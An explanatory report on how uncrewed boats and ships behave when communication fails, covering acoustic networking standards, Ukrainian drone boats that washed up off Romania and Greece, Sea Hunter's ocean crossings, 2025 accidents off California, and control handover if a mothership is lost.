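Kriewaldt traced the 160 messages lost on the way to the ship. In 82 cases the equipment failed to transmit or was restarting, while distance, a bad link or the vehicle's angle to the modem caused only 53 losses. Results improved over the trial as the weather calmed and the operators rerouted traffic by hand around the damaged modems. Storms had cancelled three days of checks before the trial began, and Kriewaldt thinks those checks would have caught many of the faults.

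The La Spezia trial tested a three-slot timetable with two AUVs and a third vehicle acting as a buoy. It showed that the software could run the whole sequence of messages, measurements and depth changes. The CoUGARs team has made more than 20 field trips, all to calm fresh water in Utah.

| Group | Moving vehicles | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seaweb gliders, 2003 | 3 | Sea |
| Trondheim Fjord network, 2011 | 2 | Sea |
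| La Spezia, 2025 | 2 | Sea |
| CoUGARs, 2025 | 3 | Lakes and reservoirs |
| Changing depth as a swarm (Cosimo and colleagues) | 3, 5 and 7 | Simulation |
| Alpha and Beta (Grimaldi and colleagues) | 2 | Simulation |

None of the groups tested in water had more than three moving vehicles, and none ran an auction. Many of the more ambitious schemes that Cosimo and colleagues review also come from simulation, including transmission schedules that adjust to traffic and gliders that position themselves to relay messages. Simulated groups that depend on frequent messages probably succeed partly because their simulators are as optimistic as the one for La Spezia.

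### JANUS and NEREUS

Vehicles from different makers often can't exchange messages because each modem company uses its own signals. JANUS, which NATO adopted as a standard in 2017, gives them a common signal. Its developers at NATO's research centre in La Spezia made it simple and robust. The basic packet holds 64 bits, of which 34 are free for content, and is sent at about 80 bit/s in a band around 11.5 kHz. Including the preamble, it lasts just over a second.

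Eight vehicles 5 km apart could each send a JANUS packet in a 35-second cycle, but each packet would carry 34 useful bits. At 100 bit/s, each vehicle could send 256 useful bits in a 47-second cycle. JANUS is therefore most useful for first contact, after which two modems can switch to a faster method that both support. Its format is public, so a navy that wants privacy must encrypt the content itself.

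Modems that share a signal still need a way to route messages through a network. The US Navy's notice *Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems (NEREUS)* (2026) asked for a prototype that would add networking and routing to acoustic modems already in service. The prototype was to link uncrewed vehicles, sensors and other equipment over wide areas and be demonstrated at sea. The Navy published the notice on 3 February and wanted replies by 19 February, only from members of one contracting consortium. DefenseScoop's *Navy eyes extended subsea network to link up its arsenal* (2026) took the demand for mature technology as a sign that the Navy wanted to move fast.

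The request covers much of what Seaweb demonstrated two decades earlier, which suggests that Seaweb never became routine equipment. In December 2026 the defence analyst David Strachan wrote in *Forward…from the Seaweb* that the fate of the NEREUS solicitation was unclear, and the Navy does not appear to have announced a contract or a cancellation.

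## Attack boats when the link is lost

An operator steers a small attack boat using live video from its camera, so losing the link cuts off the view and the controls at once. The boat, which may be carrying hundreds of kilograms of explosive, then follows the default behaviour set before launch. Navies don't publish these settings, but details that emerged after Ukrainian boats turned up on the coasts of Greece and Romania in May and June 2026 give some idea of how those boats were set.

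### Steering by video

Ukraine's best-known attack boat is the Magura V5. According to the specification from SpetsTechnoExport, the state arms trader that markets it, the boat is 5.5 metres long, cruises at 22 knots, has a range of about 830 km and carries up to 320 kg. Operators communicate with it by satellite or by radio relayed through an aircraft, and it can send back up to three video streams. An Associated Press report in Newsday describes boats of this type as remotely piloted ramming vessels.

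Radio, unlike sound underwater, is fast enough to steer a boat by video. If the picture reaches the operator half a second late, a boat at 22 knots has moved less than 6 metres.

The specification lists satellite, inertial and visual navigation. When satellite positions are missing or false, the boat can use the other two to hold a course or head for a stored point without help. But the operator also recognises the right ship and judges whether to hit it, and knowing its position doesn't help the boat do either.

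Ukraine has started to automate some of that as well. In October 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) presented an upgraded version of its larger Sea Baby boat, which it said had AI-assisted targeting that tells friend from foe and several layers of self-destruct to prevent capture. The announcement did not make clear how much a person still does during an attack.

A newer type, the Sargan-3000, has had more success against moving targets. *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the boat sank the Izumrud in July and that by mid-November Ukraine's navy had also credited it with destroying two Russian uncrewed boats. An aerial drone filmed the second of those fights, at night, so the operators may have had a view from above as well as from the boat.

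The best evidence on automation comes from four Sargans whose operators lost contact with them in June. The boats had been heading east, but at least two ended up far to the west. Nobody had set those two to finish the mission on their own, even if their software could do so.

### Depending on one company's satellites

The satellite link is usually Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX. According to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals*, Starlink lets Ukraine control boats at any range, and Russia has no equivalent for control beyond the horizon. So Russia has been using Starlink too. In June 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, reported that Ukrainian forces had destroyed a group of Russian boats attacking the Odesa region, each carrying a Starlink terminal.

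Russian units had been buying terminals in other countries. Since February, SpaceX has tried to stop this by registering Ukrainian terminals to government ID numbers and refusing service to all others in the region. Some Russian units pay Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them. Both navies therefore have boats whose control depends on a private company's decisions about who may connect and where.

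One of the earliest Ukrainian boat attacks failed in 2022 when explosive craft heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore harmlessly, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. After Musk objected, Isaacson corrected this to say that the coverage had never extended that far and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it.

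The network can also fail, as when Starlink went down worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. An outage like that cuts off every boat that relies on the service at once, so it would be a mistake to plan an attack as if the boats' links would fail independently.

### Four boats lost off Sevastopol

On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, Ukrainian operators lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats near Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, and never regained it. The fullest account is the Romanian defence ministry's statement *Comunicat de presă* (Ministerul Apărării Naționale, 2026), which includes Ukraine's reply to 14 questions from the minister, Radu Miruță.

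| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4 June, afternoon | Operators lose contact with the boats, about 250 km from the Romanian coast |
| 5 June, 06:20 | The maritime coordination centre reports a floating object near Berth 78 in the port of Constanța, and the navy alerts bomb-disposal divers |
| 09:54 | Ukraine warns Romania that it has lost four boats and gives the period in which they will self-detonate |
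| 10:27 | The boat at Berth 78 explodes, without casualties |
| About 11:00 | Border police pass on a coast guard ship's report of a second blast, outside the port |
| About 13:00 | The coast guard hears from merchant ships about two more blasts, further out at sea |
| 14:35 | Romania ends the operation, with all four boats confirmed destroyed |

The first boat exploded about 500 metres from an oil terminal in Romania's largest port, which Ukraine itself uses to export grain and import fuel. Authorities evacuated the port and cleared more than 1,000 people from beaches, according to MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report.

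Ukraine said Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause and called the incident isolated. It also told Romania that it could not cancel the self-detonation because it had no contact with the boats. This implies that the device runs on a preset timer, which an operator with a working link can stop. Self-detonation is presumably meant to keep the boat and its equipment out of Russian hands.

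Nobody in Constanța knew about the timer for the first three and a half hours. When the warning arrived, response teams working at Berth 78 had 33 minutes to get away. Ukraine had known since the previous afternoon that it had lost four armed boats, and a call at six that evening would have given the port more than 16 hours' notice. Romania has since asked for a permanent channel between the two navies, and they have agreed on procedures for warning each other.

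### Drifting or under power

Ukraine's navy said that day that its boat had lost control and drifted towards the coast. The distances make it hard to believe that the boat only drifted. The ministry said only that the link was lost in the "afternoon", so the table takes three possible times and shows the average speed the boat would have needed from each to reach the port by 06:20.

| Link lost at | Hours until 06:20 | Speed needed for 250 km | Speed needed for 330 km |
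| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00 | 18.3 | 7 knots | 10 knots |
| 15:00 | 15.3 | 9 knots | 12 knots |
| 18:00 | 12.3 | 11 knots | 14 knots |

The middle row gives a central estimate of roughly 9 knots, which is probably too low. The 250 km is the distance to the Romanian coast, and the nearest part of that coast is the Danube delta. From a point 250 km east of the delta, Constanța is about 330 km away. The boat may also have been in the harbour for hours before anyone reported it.

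A small boat with its engine off drifts with the current and is pushed by the wind at a few per cent of the wind speed. A generous allowance for the western Black Sea would be 2 knots from the current and 1 knot from the wind. At that combined speed of 3 knots, the boat would have covered about 85 km in 15 hours and needed almost two days to reach Romania. Judging by these times and distances, the engine was very probably running for much of the way, though neither government has said so in the statements above.

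The boat could have held the average speed of 9 knots all night. If a Sargan cruises as fast as a Magura, the boat could also have covered the 250 km at 22 knots in about six hours, then floated in the harbour with an empty tank. The authorities reported a floating object, and it was still at the same berth four hours later, which fits a boat that had stopped.

If the engine was running, some instruction or fault was steering the boat west. It was not continuing on its last course, which led east. A default that sends the boat home fits better, since Ukraine's ports are on the western side of the Black Sea. But Odesa lies north-west of the boats' position and Constanța almost due west, and the two bearings differ by about 60 degrees. Ordinary navigation drift is much too small to explain that gap. A false satellite position or a badly chosen return point could explain it.

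The other possibility is that the boats had no working default and kept going under power with nothing correcting their course. Two of the four arrived at the same port, so a random fault in each boat is unlikely, and a common cause, such as the same software setting or the same false signal, is more plausible. Only the speed counts against drifting, since four drifting boats would also have gone the same way. A return gone wrong seems the likeliest explanation, though the evidence for it is thin. Under any of these explanations, the boat needed some luck to get past the port's breakwaters and reach Berth 78.

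### Other boats off Romania

The incident may not have been isolated. On 10 July, Miruță confirmed five more cases in which Romania had destroyed drone remains that appeared at sea, some with explosives aboard (Tescan 2026, *Radu Miruță confirmă alte cinci incidente cu drone pe mare*). Four of the five came before the Constanța blast and one after it, according to BlackSeaNews' *Румунія заявила про знищення морських дронів у Чорному морі*.

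In August a Romanian F-16 destroyed a sea drone with its gun a few hundred metres from the works at Neptun Deep, an offshore gas project. Miruță announced that the drone was loaded with explosives, but his ministry did not confirm this and he edited his post (Dumitru, 2026, *Dronă marină încărcată cu explozibil, distrusă de un F-16 românesc*). These reports don't establish who launched each craft, and Russia has sea drones too, but they suggest that stray armed boats are a recurring hazard in that part of the Black Sea.

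### The boat with its engine running

A month before Constanța, on 7 May 2026, fishermen found a black boat about five metres long near Cape Doukato, at the south-western tip of the Greek island of Lefkada. Most reports put it in a sea cave. A local resident gave a fuller account in Naval News' *Mystery USV Possibly Linked to Ukraine Found by Greek Fishermen* (2026), saying the boat was repeatedly circling the same area with its engines running. The fishermen towed it by rope to the harbour, where the engine started again while the boat was tied up, and people feared it would hit the rocks or other boats.

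Sources at first disagreed about the type of boat found in the Greek cave. Greek officials called it a Magura V3. *A 'Wandering Cossack' in the Mediterranean* (Schrijver, 2026) reports that Militarnyi, a Ukrainian defence outlet, thought the photographs looked more like a V5. In Covert Shores' *Ukrainian Surface Drone (USV) Found In Greek Cave*, the naval analyst H. I. Sutton identified the boat as a variant of the Kozak Mamay, a different Ukrainian type. He warned that many of the circulating pictures were AI-generated or AI-altered, and used only those he judged real. He saw what appeared to be a Starlink antenna, a second antenna, a camera, and three impact fuses on the bow.

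The reports on explosives varied even more.

| Source | Explosives aboard |
| --- | --- |
| Nikolaos Spanos, retired coast guard admiral, in the first days | At least 300 kg, with the switches set to "unsafe" |
| Bomb-disposal team, reported on 8 May | Detonators but no explosives |
| An unnamed official quoted by Reuters, 8 May | Loaded, though the army could not confirm it |
| TT, the Swedish news agency, 6 June | About 70 kg |

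The first three come from Naval News, The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026) and Souliotis and Maltezou's *Discovery of Ukrainian-made USV in Greek cave prompts investigation*. The last, in Nyheter24's *Havsdrönare dök upp i Grekland* (2026), is the most credible because it came a month later, after Greece had examined the boat and formally protested that it could have killed innocent people. The protest would have made little sense if the boat had been empty.

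The Greek general staff concluded that the boat was Ukrainian and that Ukraine had used it in operations against Russia's "shadow fleet", tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions, according to Радіо Свобода's *У МЗС України вибачилися перед Грецією через морський дрон біля Лефкади*. Greece first protested in late May, and 24 Канал's *Другий демарш Україні* (2026) reported a second protest on 4 June. Ukraine accepted responsibility on 5 June, the day of the Constanța explosion, according to Τελόπουλος (2026), in *Το Κίεβο ανέλαβε την ευθύνη για το drone που βρέθηκε στη Λευκάδα*. Ukraine apologised and attributed the incident to circumstances that Russia's aggression had caused. Its foreign ministry spokesman also stressed Ukraine's commitment to civilian safety at sea, according to Dubovyk (2026), in *Maritime Tension*.

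Ukraine's apology did not explain why the boat was there. A maritime security source told Reuters that it might have drifted off course after a signal failure or been part of a shipment. The boat's engine was still running, so it still had fuel, and The Maritime Executive inferred from this that it had recently been on an operation. If it was a V5 with the published range, it probably hadn't come directly from Zawiya in western Libya, where unverified reports place a Ukrainian launch site. Zawiya is about 950 km from Lefkada in a straight line, which is beyond that range.

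The boat may have circled because of a default setting that holds it near one point until contact returns. Many autopilots have such a setting. It could also explain why the engine restarted in the harbour, because someone had just towed the boat away from the point it was meant to hold. But a jammed rudder would also make a boat circle, and a loose wire could have restarted the engine (photographs showed exposed wiring and rough seams). If the boat was following a holding default, the setting had no effective time limit or the limit had not yet expired.

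A timer like the one on the Sargans might have been worse, because the fishermen spent some time alongside the boat and then towed it into a public marina. If the timer had run out during the tow, they would probably have died.

### The attack at Benghazi

Despite these failures, boats succeeded far from Ukraine on 22 November 2026, when they sank the Russian corvette Merkury at its moorings in Benghazi, in eastern Libya. President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine had used seven boats and also destroyed a helicopter on the ship (Höller, 2026, *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port*). Ukraine targeted a cargo ship, the Angara, in the same operation. Reuters reported ten people injured, including Libyans, and Al Jazeera reported one death.

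Benghazi is well beyond the range of boats launched from Ukraine, so someone must have launched these from a ship or a nearer coast. With satellite control, the operator can be any distance from the boat, but fuel still limits how far the boat can travel.

The SBU said that it had run the operation with other Ukrainian forces. The number of boats and the result don't show who or what steered them on the final run. Operators watching video most likely did, as on other boats of this kind. Ukraine released footage of several boats hitting the ship. Any footage from cameras on the boats must have been sent over a working link, because the recording would otherwise have been lost with the boat. But a moored ship is also the easiest target to attack without a link, because its position is fixed and known, so a stored route could bring a boat to the pier. Benghazi is therefore not good evidence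 for or against automated attack.

The sinking also does not show how reliable each boat was. If each of seven boats had only a 30 per cent chance of reaching the ship, at least one would get through 92 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes the boats fail independently, but they may not, since the four Sargans all lost contact on the same afternoon.

Two naval officers from the coalition that supports Ukraine's navy said in 2026 that the success rate of Ukraine's attack boats had plummeted as Russia adapted, according to The Maritime Executive. Ukraine publishes video of hits, but misses become known mainly when a boat washes up in another country.

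### Stop, return, continue or scuttle

Planners can choose among four main defaults for a lost link, and they can combine them.

The Sargans would have stayed away from Romania if they had stopped when the link failed. Their self-destruct clocks ran for between 16 and 22 hours after that, depending on when in the afternoon it happened. A boat drifting at 3 knots covers 90 to 125 km in that time, so all four would have exploded at least 125 km short of the coast. However, Russia could easily collect a boat drifting off Sevastopol, which is a good reason to add the clock. A drifting boat is also armed and hard for other ships to see because it is low and dark.

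A clock of 16 to 22 hours makes more sense for a boat that stops than for one that keeps moving. A boat explodes before it reaches a foreign shore only if its speed multiplied by the time limit is less than the distance to that shore. With 250 km to go, the limit must be under 45 hours at 3 knots, 15 hours at 9 knots or 6 hours at 22 knots, so this clock is safe only at the slowest of these speeds. Ukraine's planners may have expected a lost boat to drift, as its navy said this one did, or they may have set the clock to the length of the mission without considering Romania.

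**Return** saves the boat, and it is the obvious choice over a short distance with a good position. But it needs a position estimate, and the same enemy action that cuts the link may also falsify the satellite position. A wrong estimate then sends an armed boat under power towards whatever coast is in the way, as may have happened at Constanța. A sensible return default would stop the boat once the satellite and inertial positions disagreed.

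**Continue** is the only default that still offers a chance of a hit. It does little harm on an unarmed survey boat, but on an attack boat it means that people decide at launch to strike and can't reverse that decision, even if the target has moved or a civilian ship has taken its place. The four Sargans would have continued east, away from Romania, with nobody able to call them off.

**Scuttling** destroys the boat with an explosion or sinks it by letting in water. Links often come back, so scuttling as soon as one drops could waste the boat. The Starlink outage of July 2025 lasted about two and a half hours, and a boat set to scuttle immediately would have been lost unnecessarily. To outlast a similar outage but still sink within the six hours given above, a fast boat 250 km from a neutral coast would need a delay of between about two and a half and six hours. Sinking without an explosion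 is safer for anyone nearby, but it leaves the charge on the seabed.

Romania wants a limit based on place instead of time. In its July statement, the ministry asked Ukraine to program every boat in the Black Sea to self-detonate in a safe area outside Romania's zones of interest. Ten days later, Miruță suggested that boats that enter Romanian territorial waters after losing contact with their operator should check that they are not near critical infrastructure and then blow themselves up (Moldovan, 2026, *Radu Miruță*).

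Triggering the device at the edge of territorial waters would keep the blast about 22 km from the port, provided the boat's position estimate is right. If the boat loses satellite positioning and its inertial system drifts by 2 km an hour, the estimate could be off by up to 30 km after 15 hours. The boat could then be in the harbour while its software places it outside territorial waters. The check for infrastructure relies on the same estimate, and it leaves a boat that comes to rest beside an oil terminal armed and without further instructions.

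Neptun Deep is a harder case because it lies some 160 km offshore, far outside territorial waters. A boat that strayed there would not cross the line Miruță proposed in July. The ministry's earlier wording, "zones of interest", would cover Neptun Deep, but only if Romania gave Ukraine the zones' coordinates and someone loaded them into each boat before launch.

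## Large crewless ships on long voyages

A crewless ship crossing an ocean has to keep running for weeks, compared with a day or two for an attack boat. It usually has a satellite link, but nobody steers it by video. Supervisors ashore or on another ship read its reports and change its orders when needed, and otherwise leave the software to hold the course and keep clear of traffic. On the best-documented ocean crossing, the software steered well but an engine caused problems.

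### Built to follow submarines

In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started a programme called ACTUV to build an unarmed ship that could follow a diesel-electric submarine for weeks. An aircraft or other sensor would report a possible submarine. The ship would sprint to the area, find the submarine with its own sonar and stay close behind it, as far as the submarine's home port if necessary. People ashore would check in from time to time and set the overall goals, and a sailor could call the ship off by satellite if the contact proved harmless.

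The ship's main attraction was its low cost. DARPA expected it to cost at most $20,000 a day to run, compared with $700,000 for a destroyer. A 70-day pursuit, about as long as the fuel was meant to last, would therefore cost no more than running a destroyer for two days.

The defence contractor Leidos built the ship, Sea Hunter, which is 40 metres long and has a narrow hull with an outrigger on each side. It can sail 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots. Before the launch, Leidos tested the software on a 13-metre workboat, which followed 35 nautical miles of an inshore waterway on the US Gulf coast using only a chart and radar, without preset waypoints. In late 2016 Sea Hunter completed a course off San Diego without anyone directing its heading or speed. The evidence that it could do its original job of tracking submarines is much weaker, and consists of little more than a 2016 report that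 it had tracked one from 1 km away.

The Navy had asked for a ship that could resist boarders, so Sea Hunter had a smooth deck and no handrails. During the first river trials, engineers needed to get aboard, so they added handrails, a non-slip coating and a small bolted-on cabin.

### The voyage to Hawaii

In late 2018 Sea Hunter sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. According to Pressman's *'A.I., Captain'* (2019), the Navy wanted a crossing with "no human hands on". An escort ship carrying 14 support staff followed.

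One of Sea Hunter's two engines shut down about 1,500 nautical miles out, in swells of nearly 3 metres. Engineers crossed to the ship in an inflatable boat, traced the fault to a software setting and had the ship running again in under an hour. Pressman writes that they could hardly have got aboard without the added handrails. The ten-day return trip passed without incident.

Leidos's announcement in Seapower magazine mentions "very short-duration boardings" to check electrical and propulsion systems, so people probably went aboard more than once. Without the escort, the nearest help would have been at Pearl Harbor, about 700 nautical miles ahead, or almost three days at 10 knots. An engineer with remote access to the engine controls might have corrected the setting from shore, but fixing a leaking pipe would have required someone on board.

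Sea Hunter made the return crossing again in 2026, after the RIMPAC naval exercise off Hawaii. Leidos (2026) says the ship operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles but doesn't say whether an escort went with it. The company also reports 14,000 hours of autonomous operation across all its vessels, equal to one ship running for 19 months. It doesn't report how often people had to step in during those hours, which would be a better measure of how long such a ship can be left alone.

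### Sea Hunter's successors

Seahawk, a second ship of the same type as Sea Hunter, joined the Navy in 2021. The Pentagon ran a separate programme called Overlord, whose first ships were converted commercial vessels. In 2021 one of them, Ranger, test-fired a missile. Ranger and another Overlord ship, Mariner, went to the western Pacific with Sea Hunter and Seahawk in 2023.

DARPA's *NOMARS* describes Defiant, a 55-metre ship, as having "no provision, allowance, or expectation" for people aboard. In September 2025 it sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles down the US west coast in five days. Refuelling may matter as much as navigation on an ocean deployment, and DARPA says the ship later took a refuelling line and probe from another ship and received a test load of water with nobody aboard Defiant.

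| Vessel | Voyage | People nearby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sea Hunter, 2018 | San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back | 14 on an escort ship, with short boardings |
| Defiant, 2025 | 1,100 nautical miles in five days | None aboard |
| T38 Devil Ray, 2026 | Eight days, about 400 nautical miles out | None aboard, no escort |
| Sea Hunter, 2026 | Pearl Harbor to San Diego | Not stated |

The Devil Ray, an 11.5-metre catamaran made by MARTAC, is much smaller than the others. In a Navy trial off California it ran for 192 hours without an escort or chase boat, held its position far offshore and returned to port by itself, according to Shephard's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). Even at 10 knots, the trip out and back would have taken only 80 hours, so the boat probably spent most of the trial on station. For two days it ran on one of its two engines to save fuel.

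The Devil Ray's voyage is better evidence of endurance than Sea Hunter's first crossing, because nobody was close enough to help the Devil Ray. It does not show how the boat copes without a communication link, since the Devil Ray carries several radios and satellite systems and Shephard does not mention anyone switching them off.

### Nobody aboard to change a filter

Diesel fuel collects water and dirt in the tank, and rough seas stir up the sludge. Filters catch it before it reaches the engine. When a filter clogs on a crewed ship, an engineer switches the fuel to a second filter and replaces the first. On a crewless ship, the engine runs short of fuel and stops unless the designers have fitted enough spare filters, with valves that switch to them automatically. Designers need to plan in a similar way for the failure of every pump, belt, cooling pipe and sensor.

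The usual precaution against engine failure is a second engine. Suppose both engines run for the whole voyage, and each stops on average once every 1,000 hours with a fault that only a person on board can repair.

| Voyage | A given engine fails | Both fail | Both fail, if each averages 5,000 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 days | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 51% | 26% | 2% |
| 90 days | 88% | 78% | 12% |

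A second engine makes an eight-day trip fairly safe, but not a 90-day trip if the engines are only moderately reliable. The table also understates the risk because it treats failures as independent. Two engines that draw fuel from the same dirty tank or run the same faulty software may well stop together.

Congress was worried enough about engine reliability that a 2021 law required the Navy to run an engine system for 720 hours (30 days) without repairs or maintenance before its large crewless ship could enter formal development. A team working for the engine maker Caterpillar passed first, in December 2023, on land in Virginia. Four more teams followed, and then a sixth with an engine from MTU. NAVSEA, the Navy's shipbuilding command, took the MTU result as a sign that propulsion is mature enough to power a crewless ship for 30 days.

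The result doesn't justify quite that much confidence, because an engine that stops every 1,000 hours on average would still pass a 720-hour test about half the time. The test stand also doesn't reproduce waves shaking the fuel tank.

The Navy has also had some trouble replacing sailors with machines. Moldafsky and Fish report that it cut crews on earlier ships by automating some of the sailors' work. When the automation didn't perform as intended, maintenance costs rose sharply and the Navy had to put sailors back on the ships.

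Defiant has no room for a crew, so it lacks that fallback. DARPA had expected its demonstration at sea to last several months, but the ship was back in port in late September 2025, about three weeks after it set out. Engineers spent the winter making it more robust. It returned to the water in February 2026 for acceptance trials that included changes to the machinery control software, according to Naval Technology. Such interruptions are normal for a prototype, but three weeks is far short of the year at sea that DARPA designed the ship for.

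### Accidents off California in 2025

The Navy's small boats did worse in 2025 than its ships. In May, during an exercise with about 30 boats, more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which quotes a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that crews towed boats in until nine the next morning. Anduril, whose software the boats were running, blamed a software fault that it later fixed. Stopping is one of the standard defaults for a lost link, and no boat kept going without anyone in control. But a group of stopped boats at night was a hazard to everyone else in the exercise.

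The capsizing in June had nearly the opposite cause. A towboat was taking a BlackSea boat out of harbour with its engine in neutral when the engine started. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said the boat had received "an inadvertent command". According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an operator on the dock had mistakenly released the lock that kept the autonomy software off. The software had a rule to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. Towlines are normally far shorter, so the boat could not obey the rule while under tow. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized.

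The towboat's captain could not take control. Engineers later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats show more clearly which mode they are in. The link was working in this case, and it carried a message that nobody meant to send. Giving shore staff remote access to a large ship's engines, to spare them a trip like the one to Sea Hunter, carries the same risk.

In the July collision mentioned earlier, operators were still working on the stalled boat's software when the other boat hit it. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identifies the stalled boat as a Saronic Corsair, based on the footage. The other, apparently a BlackSea boat, came in fast from the side and seems to have continued on its course.

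The published accounts of these accidents do not mention jamming or a lost signal, and they do not explain why the moving boat didn't avoid the stalled one. Its avoidance software may have been off, or may have failed to detect a low grey hull among waves. A crew on the stalled boat could have radioed a warning. After the collision the Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats, according to Dawn.

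### Seahawk joins a carrier group

On 14 October 2026 the acting Navy Secretary, Hung Cao, announced that the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt had deployed with a crewless ship in its group, a first for the US Navy. The group had left San Diego in late September. Cao didn't name the ship, but Naval Today's *US Navy deploys USV with Carrier Strike Group for first time* (2026) reports that Leidos had already identified it as Seahawk. *USS Theodore Roosevelt replaces USS George Washington in the Middle East* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the carrier was in the Middle East by 23 November.

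The trip from San Diego is roughly 11,000 nautical miles. Seahawk carries the same amount of fuel as Sea Hunter, so if it made the whole trip it must have refuelled at least once. In Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, warned that frequent refuelling could mean more visits by vulnerable tankers. He also pointed out that the carrier is faster. If the carrier ran at 30 knots while Seahawk cruised at 12, they would be 432 nautical miles apart after a day, far beyond direct radio range.

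In April, sailors practised steering Seahawk by remote control from nearby. Leidos says that over longer distances the ship can switch to another communications path if the main one fails, and that it has followed its waypoints without GPS. These features help if an enemy jams a signal, but they don't provide a new commander if the controlling ship is lost.

### If the controlling ship sinks

In Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, published in November 2026, Alix Valenti asks what happens to crewless vessels when the ship controlling them sinks. A crewless ship first has to work out that its controller has sunk, but it can detect only silence, and a carrier group may also go silent on purpose. If planned silences last up to 12 hours, the software can't treat a shorter silence as a sign that the controller has sunk. At 12 knots, the ship sails 144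 nautical miles in those 12 hours.

Another ship in the group could take over control, which is the option closest to what the US Navy has said it wants. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Gassler and Trinque (2026), the officials in charge of buying robotic systems and of surface warfare requirements, said that crewed ships would "assure command and control" of uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions, but they didn't describe a handover. The new controller would need the control software, the current mission plan and the codes that prove its orders are genuine. The old controller might have lost only its antenna and could start sending orders again an hour later. A ranked list of controllers, loaded before departure, would determine whose orders the uncrewed ship follows.

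People ashore could also take control. The Navy's early concept for these ships, as Moldafsky and Fish describe it, allowed for a control centre on another ship or on land. In June 2025 engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a Navy technical centre, launched a small crewless boat called Lightfish from South Carolina to show that they could control it all the way across the Atlantic, but this was a peacetime test with one boat. A shore station depends on satellite links, which an enemy able to sink a destroyer would probably also be jamming.

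The ship could carry on with its plan, as Sea Hunter was meant to do between check-ins. That is reasonable for a scout, though its reports are of little use if nobody receives them. The choice is much harder for an armed ship, and Cao has said, "Imagine having more guns out there." When Sea Hunter was new, the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, said that a person would always decide whether any armed version used lethal force. Under that rule, an armed ship could not fire its missiles without a controller.

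A crewless ship could also return home. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, has contrasted the land war in Ukraine with having to cross 5,000 nautical miles of the Pacific. At 12 knots, that distance takes 17 days and half a tank of fuel, and an unescorted crewless ship would be easy to capture on the way. A closer friendly port or meeting point makes more sense, provided someone has chosen one in advance.

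The Navy does not appear to have said publicly which of these it would use. In February Caudle said he wasn't ready to release a strategy for uncrewed systems, and he acknowledged in his guidance that the Navy had no model yet for fitting them into the fleet. A draft House defence bill would require the Navy to confirm that it has worked out how to operate crewless vessels before it accepts one. In late October, *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) still described key questions about their use as open.

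The four options work better in sequence than as alternatives. An unarmed ship like Seahawk could stay in an agreed area for the first 12 hours without contact, then accept orders from the next ship on the list or from shore. If no orders came within another day, it would head for the fallback meeting point. An enemy who learned the sequence could jam the ship for a day and a half and then wait for it at the meeting point, so the plan should include several meeting points and vary which one the ship uses.

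## Following the collision rules without a watch officer

On a crewed ship, a watch officer looks out for other vessels and decides which to keep clear of. A crewless ship can send its radar and camera images to someone ashore, but if the link fails, its software has to make those decisions alone. It has to apply the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). These rules were written for people, and several of the most important rely on judgement and contain no numbers.

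### What the rules require

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Navigation Rules* gives the full text of the collision rules. Under Rule 5, every vessel must keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means". Under Rule 7, a vessel in any doubt about whether there is a risk of collision must assume there is. The classic sign of risk is that an approaching ship's compass bearing (its direction from the observer) hardly changes. Rule 8 calls for early action, and for a change of course or speed big enough for the other vessel to notice, so one 30-degree turn is better than six 5-degree turns.

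Three rules then settle who has to move when two powered vessels meet.

| Situation | How to recognise it | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking (Rule 13) | One vessel comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam (the line straight out to its side) | The overtaking vessel keeps clear |
| Head-on (Rule 14) | The courses are opposite or nearly so | Both turn to starboard (right) |
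| Crossing (Rule 15) | The courses cross in any other way | The vessel with the other on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead |

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel, the one that must keep clear, to act early and substantially. Under Rule 17, the other vessel, called the stand-on vessel, holds its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict where it will be. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is clearly not doing its part, and must manoeuvre once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone.

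Following the other rules exactly is still not enough. Under Rule 2, dangers can make it necessary to depart from them, and the owner, master and crew remain answerable for neglecting any precaution that ordinary seamanship requires.

### A crossing at 10 knots

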